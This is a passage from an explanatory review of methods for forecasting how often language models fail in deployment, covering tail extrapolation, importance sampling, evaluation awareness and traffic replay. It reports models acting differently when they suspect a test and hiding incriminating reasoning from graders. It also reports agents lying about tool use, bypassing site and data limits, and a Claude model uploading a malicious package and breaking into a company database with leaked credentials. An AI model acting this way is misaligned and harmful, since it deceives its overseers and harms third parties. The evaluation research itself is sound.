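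They found that the highest failure rate among n queries from one source grows in a regular way as n increases. Writing that rate as r<sub>max</sub>(n), the pattern is

$$-\ln r_{\max}(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest failure rates in the test. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest failure rate is 1% and the tenth highest is 0.1%. The tenth highest is roughly what one would expect as the maximum of 100 queries. So −ln r falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, as n rises from 100 to 1,000. If every further tenfold increase takes off another third, the worst of 100,000 queries will have a failure rate of about 13%.

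To test this, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split the queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and large "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They usually measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute.

The new method's forecasts of the worst query's failure rate were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, but 72% were within a factor of 10. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed failure rates, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, the new method was within a factor of 10 in 86% of cases.

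The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one response would contain the harmful sentence if each query were answered once. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the sentence, because small risks add up over hundreds of thousands of attempts. In another experiment, they varied the system prompt and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

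This method assumes that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. That was true in the experiments because the large and small sets came from one pool. Jones and colleagues state the assumption and say they did not study shifts between the two distributions. They hope that past usage or a small beta test can supply representative queries, but they note that attackers may adapt to a new model and that users may find new uses for it.

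### Importance sampling over a model's responses

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) also study rare failures, but in the distribution of responses to a fixed query. They began with 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

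Sampling ten thousand responses per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sample from a less safe version of the model and correct for the difference with importance weights. A harmful answer that the less safe version writes 1,000 times as often as the original model gets a weight of 1/1,000.

Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations to push it toward harmful answers. Importance sampling again requires overlap, meaning that the unsafe version must be able to write anything the original can. They can guarantee this because they design the sampling distribution themselves. At each token they can mix the two models' probabilities, so that every token the original could produce stays possible. They can also switch to the original model after the first few tokens, which keeps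 the weights from growing over a long response. If the first ten tokens come from an equal mixture and the rest from the original, no weight can exceed 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. They choose how much to steer, how much to mix and when to switch so as to keep the estimate's variance low.

Estimates from 1,000 responses per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless but leading questions, though each was tested on only 20 questions.

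Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also reduce the number of responses needed. They blend a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a version that has lost its tendency to refuse, measure how often various blends comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. With up to 30 times fewer responses, their method matched ordinary sampling at identifying requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. This is a test of ranking, so it doesn't establish how accurate the estimated rates are.

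### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues used their estimates, which take less compute, to check whether similar requests have similar failure rates. They had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had an estimated failure rate of about one in a million on the original wording and 19% on the worst paraphrase.

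The exact size of that gap is uncertain, because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check a rate of one in a million, and importance sampling tends to underestimate rates when samples are small. The high rates are more reliable, because ordinary sampling from the worst paraphrases agreed with the estimates. Gaps near this size cast doubt on bounds that assume similar inputs fail at similar rates. They also make it risky to use one test prompt to represent every user who asks the same thing.

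One query's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to deployment, and Angell and colleagues forecast the worst failure rate among many unseen queries. They randomly assigned 30% of the paraphrases to an evaluation set and the other 70% to a "deployment" set, and the forecasts were accurate. But nearly every original request would have had paraphrases in both sets, so the experiment tests whether one sample can predict another from the same pool, as in the study by Jones and colleagues.

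### Why neither method supplies missing inputs

Angell and colleagues make the failure rate r(x) easier to measure for an input the evaluator already has. Jones and colleagues predict what would happen with many more draws from the test distribution q. If ordinary tasks are missing from q, neither method gives any information about how often the model fails on them.

In the four-kind example, extrapolating from 1,000 test prompts to a million gives a forecast for 800,000 plain harmful requests, 180,000 disguised ones and 20,000 borderline questions. The larger set still has no ordinary tasks. Its worst prompt will probably be worse than any in the original test, but its average failure rate will still be about 2.7%. Importance sampling over responses could make the 1% estimate for plain harmful requests far more precise, but these requests contribute only 0.005 percentage points to the deployment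 rate.

An evaluator also cannot guarantee overlap for user messages the way Angell and colleagues do for responses. They have the weights of both models, so they can sample from either one and calculate the probability of any response. For user messages, nobody has a formula for p(x), and mixing some of p into the test would require collecting real traffic. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of ordinary users' prompts as future work. Evaluators could then sample inputs and calculate their probabilities, but the resulting rate would describe the simulated users and leave out any kind of request that the simulation never produces.

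## When the same input gets different behavior in testing and in use

Even a test made of exactly the messages that users send can give the wrong failure rate. Importance weights correct the mix of inputs, but the failure rate for each input still comes from the test. As before, let r<sub>test</sub>(x) and r<sub>use</sub>(x) be the failure rates on input x in the two settings. With perfect overlap and perfect weights, the estimate still misses the deployment rate by

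$$\sum_x p(x)\,\bigl[r_{\text{use}}(x)-r_{\text{test}}(x)\bigr]$$

Better weights and more test prompts both leave this error unchanged.

### Cues inside and outside the recorded input

A model can behave differently in testing and in use because a cue reveals that it is being tested. The remedy depends on whether that cue is part of x, the input the evaluator records. Suppose the model in the four-kind example fails on 5% of borderline questions in the test and 10% in use.

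The cue could be in the text. Perhaps all 20 test questions read like exam items, no user writes that way, and the model fails on 10% of casually worded questions, both in testing and in use. The model's behavior is then stable, and the problem is the missing overlap between test questions and user questions. An evaluator who records style will see the share of traffic covered by the test fall from 10% to 1% and can add casual questions to the test.

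Alternatively, the questions could be worded the same in both settings, but the model can search the web only in use. The weight of 4.5 is then correct, but reweighting estimates that borderline questions contribute 0.45 percentage points when they actually contribute 0.9. Testing a thousand more questions would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to the 10% rate in use.

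Whether a difference between testing and use is a hidden cue or a visible lack of overlap depends partly on what the evaluator logs. If the log has only topic and length, exam style is a hidden cue too. If the evaluator logs the available tools, the search example becomes a visible lack of overlap, because no test input comes with a search tool. Logging more shows which tests are missing, but the evaluator still has to run them.

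Writing style alone can be a cue that a model is being tested. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, one in the style of an AI researcher and one in the style of an ordinary user. They attached programming questions and asked several models whether they were in an evaluation. The researcher style raised the rate of "evaluation" answers by 13% to 27%. Even when the system prompt told the models that they were deployed, they answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time. Being asked may itself make a model suspect a test, so these rates don't show how often the models would have suspected one unprompted.

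### Replaying a model's own conversations

Williams and colleagues measured how much the testing environment alone can change a failure rate. They made their forecasts for GPT-5.4 by having it write the next response in past conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. Later they repeated the exercise with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. In that second replay, both the model and the mix of conversations match production. Apart from sampling error, any remaining difference must come from the environment, which includes the software that generates responses and the tools the model can use. The error in the original forecast is the product of two factors:

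$$\frac{\text{production rate}}{\text{forecast}}=\underbrace{\frac{\text{production rate}}{\text{own-conversation replay}}}_{\text{environment}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\text{own-conversation replay}}{\text{forecast}}}_{\text{change in conversations}}$$

The two factors can partly cancel each other out, but the environment contributed most to the largest errors. If the replay environment had matched production perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

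The worst forecast was for the model's use of its browser as a calculator, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been much closer. The change in conversations accounts for at most a factor of 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of 8. GPT-5.4 therefore did this at most about 4 times per 100,000 turns when it replayed its own conversations, compared with 35 times in production. The inputs came from the same distribution, so every importance weight was 1.

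Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the sampling pipeline and the production one, which they have since fixed. The mismatch affected some tool-related failures more than others. Their forecast for lying about tools was 198.2 per 100,000, close to the actual 206.8, so a developer could not have corrected the forecasts by applying the same factor to every category.

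GPT-5.4 showed little sign of taking the replays for tests. Its predicted rate of mentioning that it was in an evaluation was 2.7 per 100,000 turns, compared with 2.2 in production. A model may not write down every suspicion that it is being tested, but a missing or altered tool can change its behavior even when it suspects nothing.

Before a release, a developer can check for environment mismatch by replaying the current model's conversations and comparing its behavior rates in the replay with those in production. The developer can use the difference to correct a forecast for the next model, but only by assuming that both models respond to the mismatch in the same way. That assumption is doubtful if the next model uses its tools differently.

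### Separating the task from the environment

A test of an agent can look artificial because of what the evaluator asks it to do or because of how the simulated users and tools respond. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separated these causes. They started with logs of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model summarize the task in each log. The tested model then did the same task in an imitation of Claude Code, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and produced the tool results.

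The researchers showed models pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the evaluation. Most did worse than guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. These models could therefore find little that distinguished the simulated environment from the real one, though a better detector might find more.

The researchers then used the same environment for tasks designed to tempt a model into sabotage. The model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and might, for example, have to help make another model less inclined to preserve itself. Every model judged the records of these tasks to be more test-like than records of real use. Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, since companies probably don't yet give models such work. This suspicion need not bias the result, because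 the same task would arouse it in deployment too. The cue is in the input, and behavior can be stable between testing and use, but current traffic has few such inputs.

The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without a reasoning step and 17.1% with one. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. An automated grader flagged some attempts, but human reviewers checked a subset and judged them all false alarms. With no confirmed sabotage, the results cannot show whether models are less likely to sabotage when they suspect a test.

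### Rewriting test prompts to look like deployment

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how models' behavior changes when test prompts look more like real use. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite 371 role-playing scenarios to be more natural, producing seven versions of each. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, scored how much each version looked like real use. The researchers kept the highest-scoring version, or the original if no rewrite scored higher. Six models answered both the original prompts and the selected ones, and other models labeled each answer honest, deceptive or a refusal.

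After rewriting, the share of deceptive answers fell by an average of 25.49 percentage points. Honest answers rose by 12.63 points and refusals by 12.82. Deception fell most in Llama 3.3 70B, by 39.08 points, but the probe had been trained on activations from a Llama model, so the rewrites may have been tuned to Llama 3.3 70B. The drop for GPT-OSS-20B was 2.70 points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

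Here the models behaved worse on the test-like prompts, so the original test would have overstated deception in use. This is the opposite of the usual fear, which is that models hide bad behavior during tests. However, the rewrites may have changed more than realism. One original prompt casts the model as an employee who wants to spread rumors about a co-worker, then has a colleague ask about that co-worker, so a deceptive answer fits the assigned role. In the rewrite, a user asks for advice on how to reinforce the rumors, so the model can advise or refuse but has much less reason to lie. Xiong and colleagues checked all the rewrites by hand for the same intent, but the model's role clearly changed in this example.

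Most of the prompts also still looked like tests after rewriting, with only 26.4% passing the probe's threshold for looking like deployment, up from 14.8%. Because rewriting changed the text, the experiment compares failure rates on two different inputs. It gives evidence that wording matters, which an evaluator can address with more realistic prompts, but it cannot show how the models would respond to identical text outside a test.

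### Recognizing a test and acting on it

A model can recognize every test and behave no differently, so a recognition rate is not a measure of bias. Suppose that recognition is the only thing that changes behavior. Let a<sub>test</sub> and a<sub>use</sub> be the shares of interactions in which the model believes it is being tested, and let f<sub>aware</sub> and f<sub>unaware</sub> be its failure rates with and without that belief. For the same mix of inputs, and if each failure rate is the same in both settings,

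$$r_{\text{use}}-r_{\text{test}}=(a_{\text{test}}-a_{\text{use}})\,(f_{\text{unaware}}-f_{\text{aware}})$$

If a model suspects a test in 30% of test runs and never in use, and suspicion lowers its failure rate from 10% to 5%, the test will measure a failure rate of 8.5% when the deployment rate is 10%. If suspicion doesn't change the failure rate, the test will measure the deployment rate correctly even if the model recognizes every test. An evaluator who doesn't know how much suspicion changes the failure rate knows only that the error is no larger than the difference between the recognition rates in testing and in use. A difference of 12.7 percentage points would allow an error of up to 12.7 points, which is far too large for predicting a failure that occurs once in 10,000 messages.

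Both recognition rates are hard to measure, because asking a model whether it was being tested can suggest the idea, while counting only unprompted mentions misses cases where the model recognizes a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

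Donnelly and colleagues looked for a way to detect unspoken recognition. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognized a test, while keeping any mention of the test out of its reasoning. They tried ten probes and two other families of methods for reading a model's internal activations, but none could reliably predict when the sign would appear. The ordinary version of the model mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.5% of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with real users, compared with 14.0% on the HarmBench safety test. Assuming that a<sub>use</sub> is zero could therefore exaggerate the bias.

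To test whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behavior, researchers insert or remove statements about being tested in its reasoning, then let it continue and see whether its actions change. Comparing runs with and without stated suspicion is not enough, because a blatantly harmful request may cause both suspicion and a refusal, even if neither causes the other.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews these experiments, which have given mixed results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had little causal effect on the benchmark behavior of open-weight reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that stated awareness was associated with safer behavior across models and made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a benchmark of national-security and public-safety risks. Donnelly and colleagues add two studies in which interventions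 changed behavior. Schoen and colleagues edited models' reasoning about tests, which changed how often the models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem altered awareness through models' internal activations, and the effects differed between models in both direction and size.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating evaluation awareness as one thing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares six ways of measuring it in open models and finds that the measures barely correlate, though detecting a test does measurably affect safety results. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that the effect depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is taking. Models are more likely to comply when they reason that they are taking a capabilities test. A model that suspects a safety test might well refuse the same request. The evidence supports an effect for some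 models on some tests, but it does not establish how often recognizing a test changes behavior in general.

The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Many researchers interpret better behavior under observation as scheming, where a model hides its real aims. Baek and colleagues propose that models may instead be trying to please AI researchers. They compared GPT-OSS-20B's internal features as it processed responses written under monitored and unmonitored conditions. Features related to ratings differed about three times as much as those in any other group, including features related to getting caught. The differences were small, and the researchers say their methods cannot separate the two explanations. If models sometimes act out the misbehavior a test seems to invite, the test will overstate how often they misbehave in deployment, so evaluators can't assume that awareness of being tested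 always makes a model look safer.

### When a model says that it is in a simulation

In several cybersecurity exercises, Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. This gave Anthropic an unusual chance to examine their behavior on real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It then used credentials leaked from one of the 15 systems that installed the package to get into a security company's database.

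Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation for its actions, which would have meant that the model might behave well once it knew the targets were real. To check, its researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

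Another model in the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. Clues that nobody had authorized the attack sharply reduced how often the model went ahead. Its beliefs about permission seem to have mattered more than whether the target was real.

Anthropic later built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their rate on real systems could be close to 30% or far below it, and Anthropic is cautious about generalizing from the copy.

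### The limits of realistic testing

The most direct way to remove environment mismatch would be to test agents on the systems they will use after release. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes what can go wrong. During evaluations and internal work, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It still suspended live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

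Keeping a tested agent off live sites makes the test safer but less like deployment. A user's request to find a public record can have the same wording in both settings, but a deployed agent can reach the live site while a tested one gets a copy, a simulated page or nothing. If the evaluator records only the request, the two settings appear to overlap perfectly because the data omit this difference. A test on copied sites can still measure how often Claude submits a form it shouldn't, but the result predicts the rate on real sites only if Claude behaves the same way on both.

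## Drawing test inputs from deployment traffic

Overlap stops being a problem if the test is a random sample of real traffic. Every message then has the same chance of entering the test, so q(x) equals p(x), every importance weight is 1, and the raw failure rate estimates the deployment rate. The evaluator needs no classifier or list of categories. Even requests that nobody would think to put in a safety test enter it in proportion to how often users send them.

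A new model has no traffic before its release, so the developer has to borrow an earlier model's. Let p<sub>old</sub> and r<sub>old</sub> be the earlier model's traffic and failure rates, and p<sub>new</sub> and r<sub>new</sub> the new model's. Then

$$\underbrace{\sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\,r_{\text{old}}(x)}_{\text{previous rate}}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\,r_{\text{new}}(x)}_{\text{replay}}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x)\,r_{\text{new}}(x)}_{\text{deployment rate}}$$

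Replaying old conversations with the new model updates the failure rates but still uses the old traffic. A developer could instead assume that the previous rate will persist, so replay is worth doing only if it forecasts better than that assumption.

### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI calls its version of replay deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
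2. Have the new model write the next response, in an environment as close to production as possible.
3. Search the responses with an automated auditor for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the results.

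The simulation stops after one response, so it leaves out how users would react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. The 20 categories were 11 kinds of disallowed content and nine other behaviors, mostly forms of deception, such as inventing facts or claiming to be working in the background.

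Replayed conversations look much like real ones to a model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of production conversations.

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the replays and the production traffic, so a close match means the two agree by that grader's standard. If the grader misses some kind of failure, it will be missing from both rates and the forecast will still look accurate.

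### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues made 60 forecasts, one for each category in each of three releases. The correlation between forecast and production rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 6.7 or 15. Only the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind to the outcomes, and the other 40 were retrospective.

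A correlation of 0.91 is limited evidence of accurate forecasting, because some failures are far more common than others in every model. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 production turns, but mentioned being in an evaluation in only 2. Any forecast that puts the categories in roughly the right order will correlate well with the outcomes. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.2's rates would persist. Both forecasts have a median error of about 1.5.

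The formal comparison scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than the previous rates' average (p = 0.66). Common failures have the most influence on this score, so a few categories largely decided the result. Replay did best on lying about tools, where it predicted most of a threefold rise. It did worst on fabricated facts, forecasting 127 per 100,000. GPT-5.2's rate was 268, and GPT-5.4's turned out to be 322. Its next worst result was on calculator hacking, where the replay environment did not match production.

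Williams and colleagues point out that replay had a smaller error than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Part of this difference comes from how the groups are defined, since the previous rate must be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. A developer also cannot know before release which group a category will fall into.

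A developer does know when replay predicts a large change. For the nine disallowed-content categories over three releases, comparing the replayed rates of successive models gives 12 predicted changes of at least 1.5. The production rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of them, and by at least that much in 7. A large predicted change is therefore a useful warning, even though the forecast rates have so far been no more accurate overall than the previous model's rates.

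### The preregistration and its corrections

Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, six days before the measurement period began. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered revised forecasts on April 20. They first looked at the production results on April 21, then found two errors in the figures that they had registered for comparison. Williams and colleagues report the outcome at each stage:

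| Forecasts | Better than previous rates | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories | 0.13 |
| April 20, after changes to the simulation | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the outcomes were known | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

One error was in the forecasts from Challenging Prompts. The other was a copying mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rates look like a much worse forecast than they were. Fixing the copying mistake accounts for the whole rise in the first p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

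Both corrections counted against the researchers' own method, which is a reason to trust their account. But the earliest forecasts, the only ones made before the measurement period, had no statistically significant advantage over either alternative. The researchers made the April forecasts after release, but without seeing the outcomes. Because of the late correction, Williams and colleagues do not call the final result against Challenging Prompts confirmatory. Replay did not significantly outperform the previous rates at any stage.

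OpenAI had also published forecasts in GPT-5.4's system card. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, a failure rate of 46.6 per 100,000. It expected fewer failures in production because other safeguards would also be operating. The revised, more realistic simulation lowered the forecast to 36.5, but the measured rate was 63.4, so the revision made the forecast for this category less accurate.

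### Looking for unexpected failures

A random sample of traffic can also reveal kinds of failure nobody was looking for. Williams and colleagues ran their auditor on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking before release. The earlier conversations didn't need to contain the behavior, because the new model produced it when asked ordinary questions. This is only one retrospective success, and the behavior was fairly common.

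For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. A behavior that common would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. Their audit of the production traffic found no new kind of misalignment. The prediction depends on the researchers' assumption that the auditor catches every kind of misbehavior that appears at least 10 times.

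### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators have no access to OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed in 2023 and 2024 to share their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent production traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

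Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in production, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

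The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, such as lying about tools and misreporting whether a task is finished. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme misses probably dominate that figure, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. A lack of overlap between the sampled conversations and agentic work would produce this weakness. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, 3% consisted of a single greeting, and people did not yet use chatbots for long tasks with many tools.

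Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled errors for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that writes synthetic conversations to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs among the 11 models they shared. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may reflect general quality and common failures. Agreement on which model is better is also no evidence of how often any of them fails in use, and the other companies' production rates are private.

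### Simulating tools for coding agents

Because developers can't safely run an unreleased agent on live systems, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, choosing tasks for which they had the complete state of the code.

The imitating model had access to the record of the original task, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only connections to network services. To measure realism, a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated continuation of each task and picked the one it classified as real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the model had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

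GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so the discriminator may have missed the same flaws that GPT-5.4 did. The aim is also to produce the right failure rates, which takes more than looking real. The researchers therefore replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4 and found rates of misaligned behavior close to those in real use. That check can't show whether the method works for a new model that works differently. The record of the original task becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from the old one's, and a forecast would be most valuable when they diverge widely.

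OpenAI later used the method on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's records received about 53% fewer flags for serious misalignment. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about internal use, because its employees' tasks differ from its customers' tasks. The grader based its flags on the model's chain of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Part of the drop could therefore come from the grader missing more of Astra's misbehavior.

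### Where overlap is still missing

A random sample covers only the traffic it is drawn from. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex, OpenAI's employees, Temporary Chats (which users choose when they don't want a chat saved) and any conversation with an attached file. A request to summarize an attached contract could therefore never enter the test, however many conversations they replayed. They checked the forecasts against production traffic with the same exclusions, so the accuracy figures don't show how accurate the forecasts are for the excluded traffic. If that traffic made up 40% of all messages, then without further assumptions the possible deployment rates would span 40 percentage points.

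Old conversations also can't contain requests that depend on a tool or ability the old model lacked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures, and restored limited access. A small trial like this provides the first sample of inputs for a new feature, though early users may not be typical.

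Ordinary use also changes over time, so Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent traffic to reduce the resulting error. They also caution that a forecasting record based on similar chat models is no evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what models can do.

Attackers are a harder case because they change their behavior in response to the model. In an old conversation, an attacker's second message responds to the old model's refusal, and a new model might have refused differently or not at all. Successful attacks also spread. Suppose a jailbreak makes up 1 in 100,000 old messages and works on the new model half the time. Replay correctly counts 0.5 failures per 100,000 messages, but if users discover that the jailbreak works and its share rises to 1 in 1,000, it will cause 50 failures per 100,000 messages.

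A developer can calculate the effect of such a scenario before release by giving the replayed jailbreak a weight of 100. But in 200,000 replays the calculation would rest on about two conversations, and a developer can't do it at all for attacks that nobody has tried yet. The forecast record is of little help here because the measurement period for GPT-5.4 ended three weeks after release.

OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A set of 200,000 replays would contain one failure of that frequency on average, and would contain none 37% of the time. If a model received a billion messages a day, the same failure would occur 5,000 times daily.

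### Oversampling risky traffic

Most messages replayed from a uniform sample rarely cause failures. Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling as a future improvement. The developer sorts the traffic into groups, samples the risky groups at a higher rate than the rest, and corrects for this with importance weights. The developer knows these weights exactly because it sets the sampling probabilities.

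Suppose the developer in the four-kind example replays 1,000 messages from real traffic:

| Kind of message | Share of traffic | Messages replayed | Weight | Failures | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0.5% | 50 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Disguised harmful requests | 0.5% | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Borderline questions | 9% | 600 | 0.15 | 30 | 0.45 |
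| Ordinary tasks | 90% | 300 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | | 36 | 0.51 |

The raw failure rate is 3.6% and the weighted rate is 0.51%. If the model fails on one ordinary task in 10,000, the standard error is about 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.23 for a uniform sample of the same size. The effective sample size is only about 370, but this doesn't hurt the precision of the estimate because the heavily weighted messages almost never cause failures.

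If the model failed on one ordinary task in 20, which the original test could not reveal, this sample would contain about 15 such failures, and the estimate would be about 5%. Even zero failures in 300 ordinary tasks would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 1% on those tasks, which would add 0.9 points.

The estimate remains correct on average even if the program that sorts the messages makes mistakes, because a disguised request placed among the ordinary tasks still has a known chance of selection. Mistakes do make the estimate less precise, since a single failure among the ordinary tasks adds 0.3 points to it.

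Every message must have a nonzero chance of selection. If a developer saved money by replaying no ordinary tasks, the sample, like the original test, could not be reweighted to predict deployment behavior. Challenging Prompts have no exact weights because OpenAI did not pick them with known probabilities. OpenAI describes LASER, a newer tool, as combining classifiers with reasoning models to find high-value data for safety evaluation. A sample chosen with tools like this can give a deployment rate only if the developer records each conversation's chance of selection.

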